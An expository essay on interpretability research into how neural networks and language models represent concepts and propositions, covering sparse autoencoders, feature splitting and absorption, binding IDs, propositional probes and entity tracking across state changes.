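| Arrangement of n values | Dimensions | Can a linear probe pick out each value? |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | 1 | Only the two at the ends |
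| Points around a circle | 2 | Yes, but with narrower margins as n grows |
| Regular simplex | n − 1 | Yes, with every other value equally far away |

When a concept's values lie on a line, comparing scores can still identify the middle ones. Uselis and colleagues give value j the score 2jx − j² at point x, so the value equal to x scores highest. For x = 2, the values 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3. With this method, k concepts with n values each need only k dimensions, whatever n is. If every probe must instead give one fixed score for a match and another for a mismatch, they need 1 + k(n − 1). Ten concepts with ten values each would need 10 dimensions in the first case and 91 in the second. A hundred fully independent propositions would need 100 dimensions.

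The image models seem to represent each concept in an arrangement that suits it. Concepts with ordered or continuous values, such as size and position, usually took up at most four dimensions, and often only one or two, while concepts with separate categories took up more. A line or curve keeps similar sizes close together, which helps if the network has to generalise from one size to the next.

There is good reason to expect a simplex in classifiers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises 2020 work by Papyan and colleagues on "neural collapse", in which the final-layer vectors for each category converge on one corner of a simplex. Later work found a similar structure in language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification. Park and colleagues extended their account from pairs such as male and female to categories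 with many members. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes their result as a polytope (a solid with flat sides), typically a simplex, whose corners are the members of the category.

*When Language Representations Interact* reports the same pattern for human languages in several language models. Three Germanic languages formed a triangle and four formed a tetrahedron, each roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family as a whole. A model could then encode a language's family separately from the specific language. The shapes alone are weak evidence, because any three points not on one line form a triangle and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. The distances are more informative, because more similar languages were closer together. This made the shapes irregular, and it means the models encoded how the languages are related as well as that they exclude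 each other.

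## Are the features found inside models atomic?

McCoy and colleagues chose their roles by hand, and Uselis and colleagues chose their concepts. Wittgenstein instead expected analysis to reveal the simple elements of language without anyone deciding beforehand what they were. Sparse autoencoders are the nearest equivalent for neural networks, because they search a model's activation vectors for features that nobody has named.

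Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the true units of a model's representations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). The *Tractatus* set similar requirements for its final analysis, and also required the resulting propositions to be logically independent.

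### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions. Researchers first run a language model on a large amount of text and collect its activation vectors at one layer. The autoencoder then processes each vector x in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, produces a list f that usually has many more entries than x. The function σ sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder with its own direction. A latent is active if its entry is above zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its entry and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.

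Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, often the sum of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. In all of them, only about 35 to 44 latents were active at a time.

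Training produces latents without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. The label is therefore a hypothesis about when the latent is active.

### Why sparsity favours combinations

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, which can conflict with atomicity even when the network's own encoding is ideal.

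Suppose a network encodes "nurse" as (1, 0) and "male" as (0, 1). Two latents with these directions reconstruct all four cases exactly. For a male nurse, (1, 1), both latents have a value of 1, so the penalty is 2. A third latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the male nurse by itself with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The table shows encoders that achieve this, with negative totals set to zero.

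| Person | "Nurse": x₁ − x₂ | "Male": x₂ − x₁ | "Male nurse": 1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse who is not male, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| man who is not a nurse, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| male nurse, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The propositions are logically independent, but no two of these latents are ever active together. The latents correspond to rows of a truth table rather than to atoms. Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the small dictionary would have 30 latents and the larger one 1,000.

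Feature splitting is the best-known sign that the features found depend on dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. It is unclear which of these four features would be atomic. We can define the general feature as "base64 letters or base64 digits or encoded ASCII", or define a specific one as "base64 and a letter". Either choice makes some features simple and the rest compound, just as there are different ways to code eight shades with three independent propositions.

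In a related failure called absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent is active instead. Chanin and colleagues described this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letters of words. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S but was inactive for "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included information about the first letter.

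| Word | Begins with S | Is "short" | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | true | false | active | inactive |
| short | true | true | inactive | active |
| long | false | false | inactive | inactive |

"This word is 'short'" implies "this word begins with S". Absorption makes the corresponding features mutually exclusive, so the "begins with S" feature is inactive when the "short" feature is active. Someone who trusted the label "begins with S" would wrongly conclude that "short" doesn't begin with S.

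One remedy is to nest dictionaries one inside another. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues required the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the vectors without using the rest. A general latent in that part then has to stay active for the special cases too. This reduces absorption, but the researcher decides where each level ends.

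*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, in which autoencoders whose dictionaries are too small merge correlated features. In the invented population from the beginning, 90 of the 100 nurses are women. Let "nurse" be (1, 0) and "female" be (0, 1), and suppose the dictionary has a latent for nurses but none for women. If the latent has the same value for every nurse, the reconstruction with the smallest squared error is the nurses' average, (1, 0.9). Greg's vector is (1, 0), but it would also be reconstructed as (1, 0.9). The latent now includes the correlation between the two properties, although the network encoded them separately.

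### Stitching dictionaries together

If an autoencoder had found every feature, a larger dictionary would not improve reconstruction. Leask and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, up to the largest size they tested.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
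| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

A larger dictionary's improvement over a smaller one could come from new features or from finer versions of old ones. To tell which, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an inserted latent lowers the error, it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the combined dictionary probably represents the same thing twice.

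Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted the latents by direction. On GPT-2 Small, adding a latent usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and they classified such latents as novel. They called the rest reconstruction latents, and used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding them.

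Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary evidently failed to capture some information about the phrase, since its error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was not, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

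Swapping in the reconstruction latents usually reduced the number of latents active at once. Some reconstruction latents had split from a broader latent, but others resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect if they were combinations of those latents.

However, the latents are less arbitrary than the colour codes. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of the latents had a close counterpart. A dictionary of a given size is therefore fairly reproducible, but the method doesn't single out one size as correct.

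The stitching results also held for two autoencoders, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on the larger model Gemma 2 2B. The cut-off for counting a feature as new had to be 0.4 there instead of 0.7, so the boundary between a new feature and a variant of an old one is approximate and depends on the model.

### Taking latents apart

Completeness and atomicity are separate requirements, because a dictionary could miss some features and still contain only simple ones. To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's latents. It had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

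The parts often made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check the labels, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73 per cent of a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activation vectors, and replacing each part with its nearest match from a small autoencoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the decomposition reflects the model's own features.

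But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The Einstein latent may therefore be partly a sum of general features and partly something specific to Einstein. Decomposing the vector also does not necessarily analyse the concept. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and Californian cities are surely not part of what "Android" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued, using cups and handles as their example, that a feature associated with a concept need not be a constituent of it.

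Leask and colleagues also tested causal independence by removing the latents most relevant to one class of text and measuring how much more accuracy fell for that class's probe than for the probes for other classes. With up to 50 latents removed, scores on two datasets tended to get worse as GPT-2's dictionaries grew, though not with every increase in size, possibly because larger dictionaries spread the information about a class over more latents. If a separate latent represents each combination of properties, no small set of latents represents "nurse" alone.

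These results make it unlikely that enlarging the dictionary will eventually produce a canonical set. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models and no very large autoencoders, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### A formal definition of atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that language models have fundamental units and that a suitable autoencoder can find them. Their paper first appeared in September 2025, and they presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

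Hu and colleagues define a set of atoms by three properties. The atoms must reconstruct every activation vector exactly, each vector must use at most K of them, and any two atoms must be nearly perpendicular. Angles depend on how we measure them, and a model's behaviour doesn't determine which measure to use. If we stretch its final activation vectors along one direction and shrink its output weights to match, the angles change but every prediction stays the same. Hu and colleagues therefore rescale the space so that no direction dominates before measuring angles.

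If μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, they show that a vector's decomposition into at most K atoms is unique when

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

Two different lists of at most K atoms cannot give the same vector. If they did, subtracting one list from the other would leave a non-empty list of at most 2K atoms that sums to zero, but that few atoms with overlaps this small cannot cancel completely.

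The pentagon of five features meets this condition for one feature at a time but not for two, because its largest overlap is 0.81 and the limit for two is 1/3. For example, adding features 1 and 3 gives exactly the same vector as feature 2 with a strength of 0.62. The limit for eight features at a time is 1/15.

Hu and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder can recover which atoms are present if each latent ignores inputs below a threshold. For example, suppose each vector contains at most eight atoms with strengths of at most 1, and any two atoms overlap by at most 0.01. Interference can then give an absent atom a reading of up to 0.08 and lower a present atom's reading by up to 0.07. A threshold can separate present atoms from absent ones if every present atom has a strength above 0.15.

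They used the names of about 20,000 people, places and other entities as prompts and recorded the activation vector at each name's last token. They measured faithfulness with R², the share of the variation that the units reconstruct. They measured stability with q*, the largest share of vectors and of pairs of units for which the uniqueness condition holds when the most extreme cases are left out.

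| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of existing autoencoders | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| New units, Gemma 2 2B | 99.92% | 99.74% |
| New units, Gemma 2 9B | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| New units, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.85% | 99.95% |

The threshold made a clear difference. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, an otherwise standard autoencoder without a threshold reached 91 per cent faithfulness and 47 per cent stability, and enlarging its dictionary did not help.

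The scores for existing autoencoders, which were trained on continuous text, are less informative because Hu and colleagues tested them on isolated names. They say they included these scores to show how unreliable such reconstructions are, not to claim that their own autoencoders perform better.

Hu and colleagues' results do not establish a unique final analysis. Their uniqueness theorem shows that each vector has only one decomposition into a given set of atoms, but it does not rule out a different set that works equally well. Their autoencoder theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training must find them. They describe choosing a trained autoencoder as choosing among approximately equivalent solutions.

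The stability score is also weaker than the theorem's condition, which must hold for every pair of atoms. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 36,864 units, so a score of 99.74 per cent allows each unit to overlap too much with about 96 others on average. Those could easily be the units most similar in meaning, where confusion matters most. The rescaling also makes small overlaps easy to obtain, because it uses the dictionary itself to even out the directions. If the rescaled units have equal lengths, their average squared overlap is the smallest possible for that number of units, whatever they represent.

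The most serious concern is that the autoencoder may have memorised the names it was trained on. Its dictionary has more units than there were training names, and Hu and colleagues appear to have scored it on those same names, so it could achieve perfect scores by giving every name its own unit. They also found that larger datasets needed larger dictionaries to reach high faithfulness. They take this to mean that more data contains more atoms, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. If the atoms formed a fixed vocabulary, the required dictionary size should eventually level off.

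The units do not correspond one-to-one with names. In a comparison of training sources, each vector used about eight to ten units, and many units cover related names. One in Gemma 2 9B is active for Honolulu, Mauna Kea, "aloha" and two former mayors of Honolulu. Others are harder to interpret, such as an early-layer unit in Gemma 2 2B that is active for Beijing, the Swann Memorial Fountain, Charles Chilton and Otto Neurath. Hu and colleagues found that the new units were more consistent in meaning than neurons or existing latents, using GPT-5.2 as a judge with manual checks. Testing the autoencoder on new names, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes as Leask and colleagues did, would show whether the units are more than a compact code for the training set.

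Even if they pass those tests, they need not be logically independent. At layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, one unit is active only for Beijing and another for eight Chinese cities, including Beijing. If a name refers to Beijing, it refers to a Chinese city. The definition of an atom requires nearly perpendicular directions, but directions can be nearly perpendicular even when one unit's meaning implies another's.

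### Concepts and propositions

Even if features are simple and independent, most of them do not seem to be propositions. "Nurse," for example, is neither true nor false until it is applied to someone.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The same problem arose with Greg's and Laura's jobs. A perfect dictionary would not solve this problem if it only listed the concepts present.

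Chalmers adds that we need to identify a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. A system might represent that members of some group are often denied loans because it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. These attitudes lead to very different behavior. He proposes a long-term project of "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant attitudes to propositions over time.

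On one standard view, propositions are structures composed of concepts, and features would be parts of propositions as words are parts of sentences. Chalmers also considers the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds, which don't have concepts as parts. Knowing that the features for "kill" and "humans" are active would still not tell us which set of worlds the system represents.

A single feature can still have propositional content if something else supplies the missing parts. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees. It needs no separate symbols for temperature or the present, because its reading is always about the current temperature. A "nurse" feature that is active at the token "Greg" could represent that Greg is a nurse, if later layers treat whatever is active there as true of Greg. The feature could instead mean only that the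 passage has mentioned nurses, and its label would be "nurse" in both cases.

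## How do language models keep separate propositions apart in a text?

If a passage gives Greg's and Laura's jobs, a language model can usually answer questions about who has which job, so its activation vectors must record the pairing. Often the model does this by adding a kind of tag, itself a vector, to its encodings of both the person and the property. Feng and Steinhardt discovered these tags and called them binding IDs in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023).

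### Exchanging tags

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used passages about where two people live, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion weights, which city one of the two people lives in.

In their first experiment, the researchers copied activation vectors from one passage into another. If the vectors for "Peru", the first country in a second passage, replace those for "France", the model answers that Alice lives in Lima and still answers that Bob lives in Bangkok. Similarly, when the researchers replaced the vectors for a name, the model gave the old person's city when asked about the new person. When asked about the old person, it gave every city roughly the same probability.

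Changing one proposition left the other unchanged, which is good evidence of causal independence. However, Feng and Steinhardt held the vectors at the other tokens fixed instead of letting the model recompute them. The result therefore applies to how the model looks up facts when it answers, not to how it encodes them while processing the passage.

The vectors themselves must contain the pairing of names with countries, because the model's answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names. If the model had paired the first name with the first country because of their places in the text, its answers would have switched. LLaMA models add information about position separately at each layer, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents.

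They proposed that each vector is the sum of a content vector and a tag:

"Alice": Alice + e₁, "France": France + a₁

"Bob": Bob + e₂, "Thailand": Thailand + a₂

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tags are not directly observable, but Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two of them by subtracting the first country's vector from the second's and averaging the result over 500 samples. Because they chose the countries at random, the content cancelled out and left a₂ − a₁. Adding this difference to the vector for "France" and subtracting it from the vector for "Thailand" swaps the two tags.

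The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers, judged against the original passage. As a control, Feng and Steinhardt repeated the exchanges with random vectors of the same length.

| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
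| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model guessing between the two cities would be right about half the time, so near-zero accuracy means the model systematically gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both sides made the pairs match again and restored the original answers. The random vectors had almost no effect, so the switch depends on specific directions, not on how much the vectors change.

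The experiment shows that the model can encode who lives where separately from its encodings of the people and the countries. Each exchange of tags changes where both people live, so the experiment doesn't show that exchanging tags can change a single proposition. To change only one, an experimenter has to replace its content, as in the first experiment.

These tags are simpler than tensor-product tags, which multiply a proposition's whole grid. Adding a tag works only because each token keeps its own vector, so the model can compare tags across tokens. Summing all four vectors would lose the pairing, as summing Greg's and Laura's untagged grids did.

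The same tags also work for different kinds of fact. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from passages about three people and their countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added tags they had estimated from other tasks.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Sentences that list all the people before all the countries | 0.87 |
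| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Exchanging tags worked in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model that Feng and Steinhardt tried, and it worked better in larger models. But on a multiple-choice task, the model they used, Tulu-13b, relied on a different mechanism. The prompt assigned letters to two options, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt took a second prompt with the letters reversed and copied its vectors for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it into the first prompt. The text at those tokens was identical in the two prompts, and "Negative" came first in both, so its tag should have been the same. Yet the copy almost completely reversed the model's answers. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option,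 which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### Order in the text

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) made it clearer what the tags consist of in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They studied passages that list the contents of seven boxes, beginning for example with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order in which the passage mentioned them.

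Dai and colleagues then moved the first box's vector along this direction in equal steps. In one passage, the seven boxes contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model initially answered that Box Z contained the coffee. After one to six steps, its answers were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively. It skipped the coat, probably because order is a continuous quantity in the model and equal steps don't always land in the next box's range.

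Dai and colleagues built passages with a few extra words at the start, such as "I will find out that", to check that the direction encodes the order of the boxes rather than token position. The extra words move every later token but leave the boxes in the same order.

If tags are points along a line, they may become hard to tell apart as a list grows. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that two tags must be some distance apart. When they gave two people nearly identical tags, accuracy fell to about 50%. More distant tags worked well, even ones they had made by combining others.

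### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough for longer lists, and found that models combine it with two other signals. Their method used pairs of passages in which the three signals lead to different answers. For example:

First passage: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

Second passage: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

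Researchers copied the activation vector at the last token of the second passage into the first passage, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer depends on what that vector contains.

| Mechanism | Content of the copied vector | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
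| None of these | – | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because language models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" is computed before the model reaches "tea". The model therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector includes information about tea. It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

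A pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second passage so that Ann loves cod, which the first passage does not mention. When they copied the vector, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the vector one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

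With lists extended to 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism in Gemma-2-2b accounted for almost all the answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but for only about 20 per cent in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the correct position. So the positional signal seems to spread over neighbouring items, while the lexical and reflexive signals each single out one item.

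Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a formula. Each item's score is the height of a bell curve centred on the position, plus a bonus if the lexical signal points to the item and another if the reflexive signal does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

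The 20 per cent comes from an intervention that makes the signals conflict, so it does not measure how often the model answers correctly. In an ordinary passage, all three signals point to the same item, and the lexical and reflexive signals can correct a vague positional one. But if a model relied on position alone, its answer about Pete would depend partly on what Joe and Tim love, even though these propositions are logically independent.

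The pattern held for nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on two tasks, and for two of those models on all ten tasks. But the lexical signal weakened as Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the items. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal was almost absent for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

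### Several facts about one person

A single tag per person is not enough if a passage gives several facts about each person. "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" relates Sean to two cities, so his tag would match both. The lexical signal has the same problem, since both cities are associated with Sean.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that the vector for each city also encodes the relation. They numbered people and relations by order of appearance in the passage, which gives each city a cell in a grid.

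| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

A linear regression on the vectors at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct predicted both numbers almost perfectly. It needed only two to five dimensions, and a plot of the first two showed the cities in a rough grid. Qwen3-8B had a similar structure.

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the vector for "Berlin" across it and asked the model, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in its own cell and fell as the vector moved away. Changing the vectors along the directions of the grid also reduced accuracy much more than changing them along random directions.

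The grid reflects the meaning of relations as well as their order. When a passage said that Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, coach and editor had similar positions in the grid, and so did guard and student. It makes sense for similar relations to have similar encodings, but if nearby tags are hard to tell apart, a model may also confuse facts that involve similar relations.

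On this account, the model's encoding closely resembles a set of propositions, each with a person, a relation and a value. The evidence comes from machine-written passages in which people and relations appear in a controlled order. Dai and colleagues do not establish how a model assigns the numbers, or what it does when a word's role changes partway through a text.

### Decoding whole propositions

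If a model encodes both the words and their pairing, a researcher should be able to reconstruct the propositions. Li, Nye and Andreas made an early attempt at this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They wrote each candidate proposition as a sentence, such as one giving the amount and colour of the liquid in the second beaker, and encoded it with the same language model. They then trained a classifier to match these encodings with the vectors from the passage.

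The classifier had to identify each beaker's final contents using only the eight tokens that describe its initial contents. This was possible because the models, BART and T5, have encoders that process a passage in both directions. The vectors for an early sentence can include the effects of later ones, which is impossible in a model that works only from left to right.

The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues use the tags instead. Each passage names two people, from a list of 60, and gives each person's country of residence (16 options), a food they like (41) and their occupation (14). This allows 4,260 atomic propositions and about 127 billion sets of six. Because the probes build propositions from parts, they need only 131 directions, one for each word on the lists, and a way to match tags. The probes work in three steps.

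1. At each token, a probe for each list compares the activation vector with the directions for the words on that list. It chooses the best match, or none if every score is below a threshold.
2. For each country, food and occupation found, the method compares its tag with the tags of the names and assigns it to the best-matching person.
3. The list determines the predicate, so a country always gives a proposition about where someone lives.

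The second step requires knowing which directions in the vectors carry the tags. To find them, Feng and colleagues erased the tags in a passage by moving each pair of vectors to its midpoint, which reduced the model to chance accuracy on who lived where. They then calculated how small changes to a name's vector and a country's vector would jointly affect the probability of a correct answer. If the two changes match as tags, the probability rises above one half. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives this joint effect for every pair of directions.

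Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the tags. Swapping two people's vectors within those dimensions swapped the model's answers about them. This also worked for a third person, although the calculation had used passages about only two people.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probes' results with the answers the model gave when asked about each fact. The overlap in the table is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the correct set, divided by the number in either.

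| Passages | All six correct, probes | All six correct, asking | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

One wrong assignment in six gives an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, so most of the stories had at most one error. A method that recognised every word but assigned everything to one person would get three propositions right and three wrong, an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. The overlap on templates was also 0.33 when Feng and colleagues replaced the tag dimensions with random ones, so the result depends on the match between tags. Many of the errors in Spanish probably came from the first step instead, since the probe for foods found the right pair in only 58 per cent of passages.

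The propositions are simpler than they look because the probes never decode the predicate. If a story said that Greg hates apples and the probes detected "Greg" and "apples", the resulting proposition would be that Greg likes to eat apples. The method also can't distinguish assertions from denials or suppositions, so it doesn't identify attitudes in Chalmers's sense. It is less reliable when a passage describes more people. In a passage about three people, the matching score did not clearly distinguish the tags of the second and third.

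### When the answer and the encoding disagree

Feng and colleagues tested whether the decoded propositions stay correct when the model's answers are wrong. They began some passages with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." On template passages, the share for which the model answered every question correctly fell from 100 to 7 per cent, but the probes still decoded 98 per cent of the passages correctly. In a second test, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. None of its answers were then right. The overlap between the decoded and correct propositions was still 0.68, but the probes decoded all six propositions correctly in only 9 per cent of passages.

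A model has to represent the right answer to give the opposite, so the first result is less surprising than it sounds. But it shows that an instruction about how to answer can leave the encoding of the facts almost unchanged.

Gender stereotypes are a better test of the difference between statistical and logical independence. One passage places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then states that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. These facts settle the sex of both people, so the correlation between sex and occupation in the training text should no longer matter. Feng and colleagues asked the model for the CEO's gender, and separately checked whether the tag at "CEO" better matched "male" or "female".

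Both methods were more accurate when the passage fitted the stereotype, but the difference was significantly smaller for the tags. So in some passages the model encoded the female CEO correctly and still gave the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that the decoded propositions remain faithful in all the settings, which is too strong a claim for this one. In their discussion, they conclude that stereotypes affect the model both when it pairs the words and when it uses the pairs to answer.

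The correlation therefore doesn't prevent the model from representing a male nurse or a female CEO, but it makes the representation less reliable and affects how later layers use it. Similarly, of the two networks that encoded "nurse" and "male" in identical vectors, only one could read "male" without interference from "nurse".

When Dai and colleagues repeated this test in 2026 using the grid, the bias almost disappeared. Their decoder was right for 95 per cent of the stereotypical passages and 94 per cent of the others. This may be because they trained it on labelled examples, so it could pick up any relevant information in the vectors, whereas Feng and colleagues had derived their tag directions from the model's own responses. If so, the vectors contain an almost unbiased record, but the model doesn't make full use of it. However, the two studies used different models, which might explain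 the difference instead.

### When the facts change

All these passages describe a fixed situation, but texts often describe changes, and a reader then has to work out which propositions are still true. A model could update a complete record after every sentence, or work this out only when the question appears.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second strategy. Their passages first state the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions to add new objects, remove objects or move them between boxes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." The passage ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue. The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activation vector at that last "the".

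One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each object. For objects that the passage mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about, and reached almost 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The final vector thus holds the contents of that box, but no consistent record of the others.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because 100 objects and seven boxes give only 700 atomic propositions. The model's task at that point does not require the other boxes' contents. Li, Cao and Cheung had raised this possibility at NeurIPS 2024, when they distinguished a complete record of the world from one that keeps only what a goal requires.

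Tang and colleagues also found that probes could decode a box's earlier and final contents at around the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel. If the model worked through the changes one by one as the final token passed through its layers, probes for the earlier contents should work best in earlier layers.

This is consistent with the results on propositional probes, which read each fact from the vectors of the words that state it, because those vectors are still available to the model when the question comes. But it means that the model's "world state" is closer to an annotated copy of the text, from which the model works out propositions as they are needed, than to a state description in Carnap's sense, which gives a truth value to every atomic sentence at once.

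### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

By 2022, research on world states had produced conflicting results. Probes could recover a fair amount about the situation from models' vectors, but *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models' predictions and concluded that the models either failed to capture the state or failed to use it. A successful probe can't show which failure occurred, because the information it recovers may be a by-product that later layers ignore.

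Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, addressed part of this problem by training models on text from an artificial world where programs navigate a grid. Since they knew exactly what caused each text, they could specify which hidden variables a model might have learned to represent, and interpret the probes accordingly. No one has such a complete description of the causes of ordinary text.

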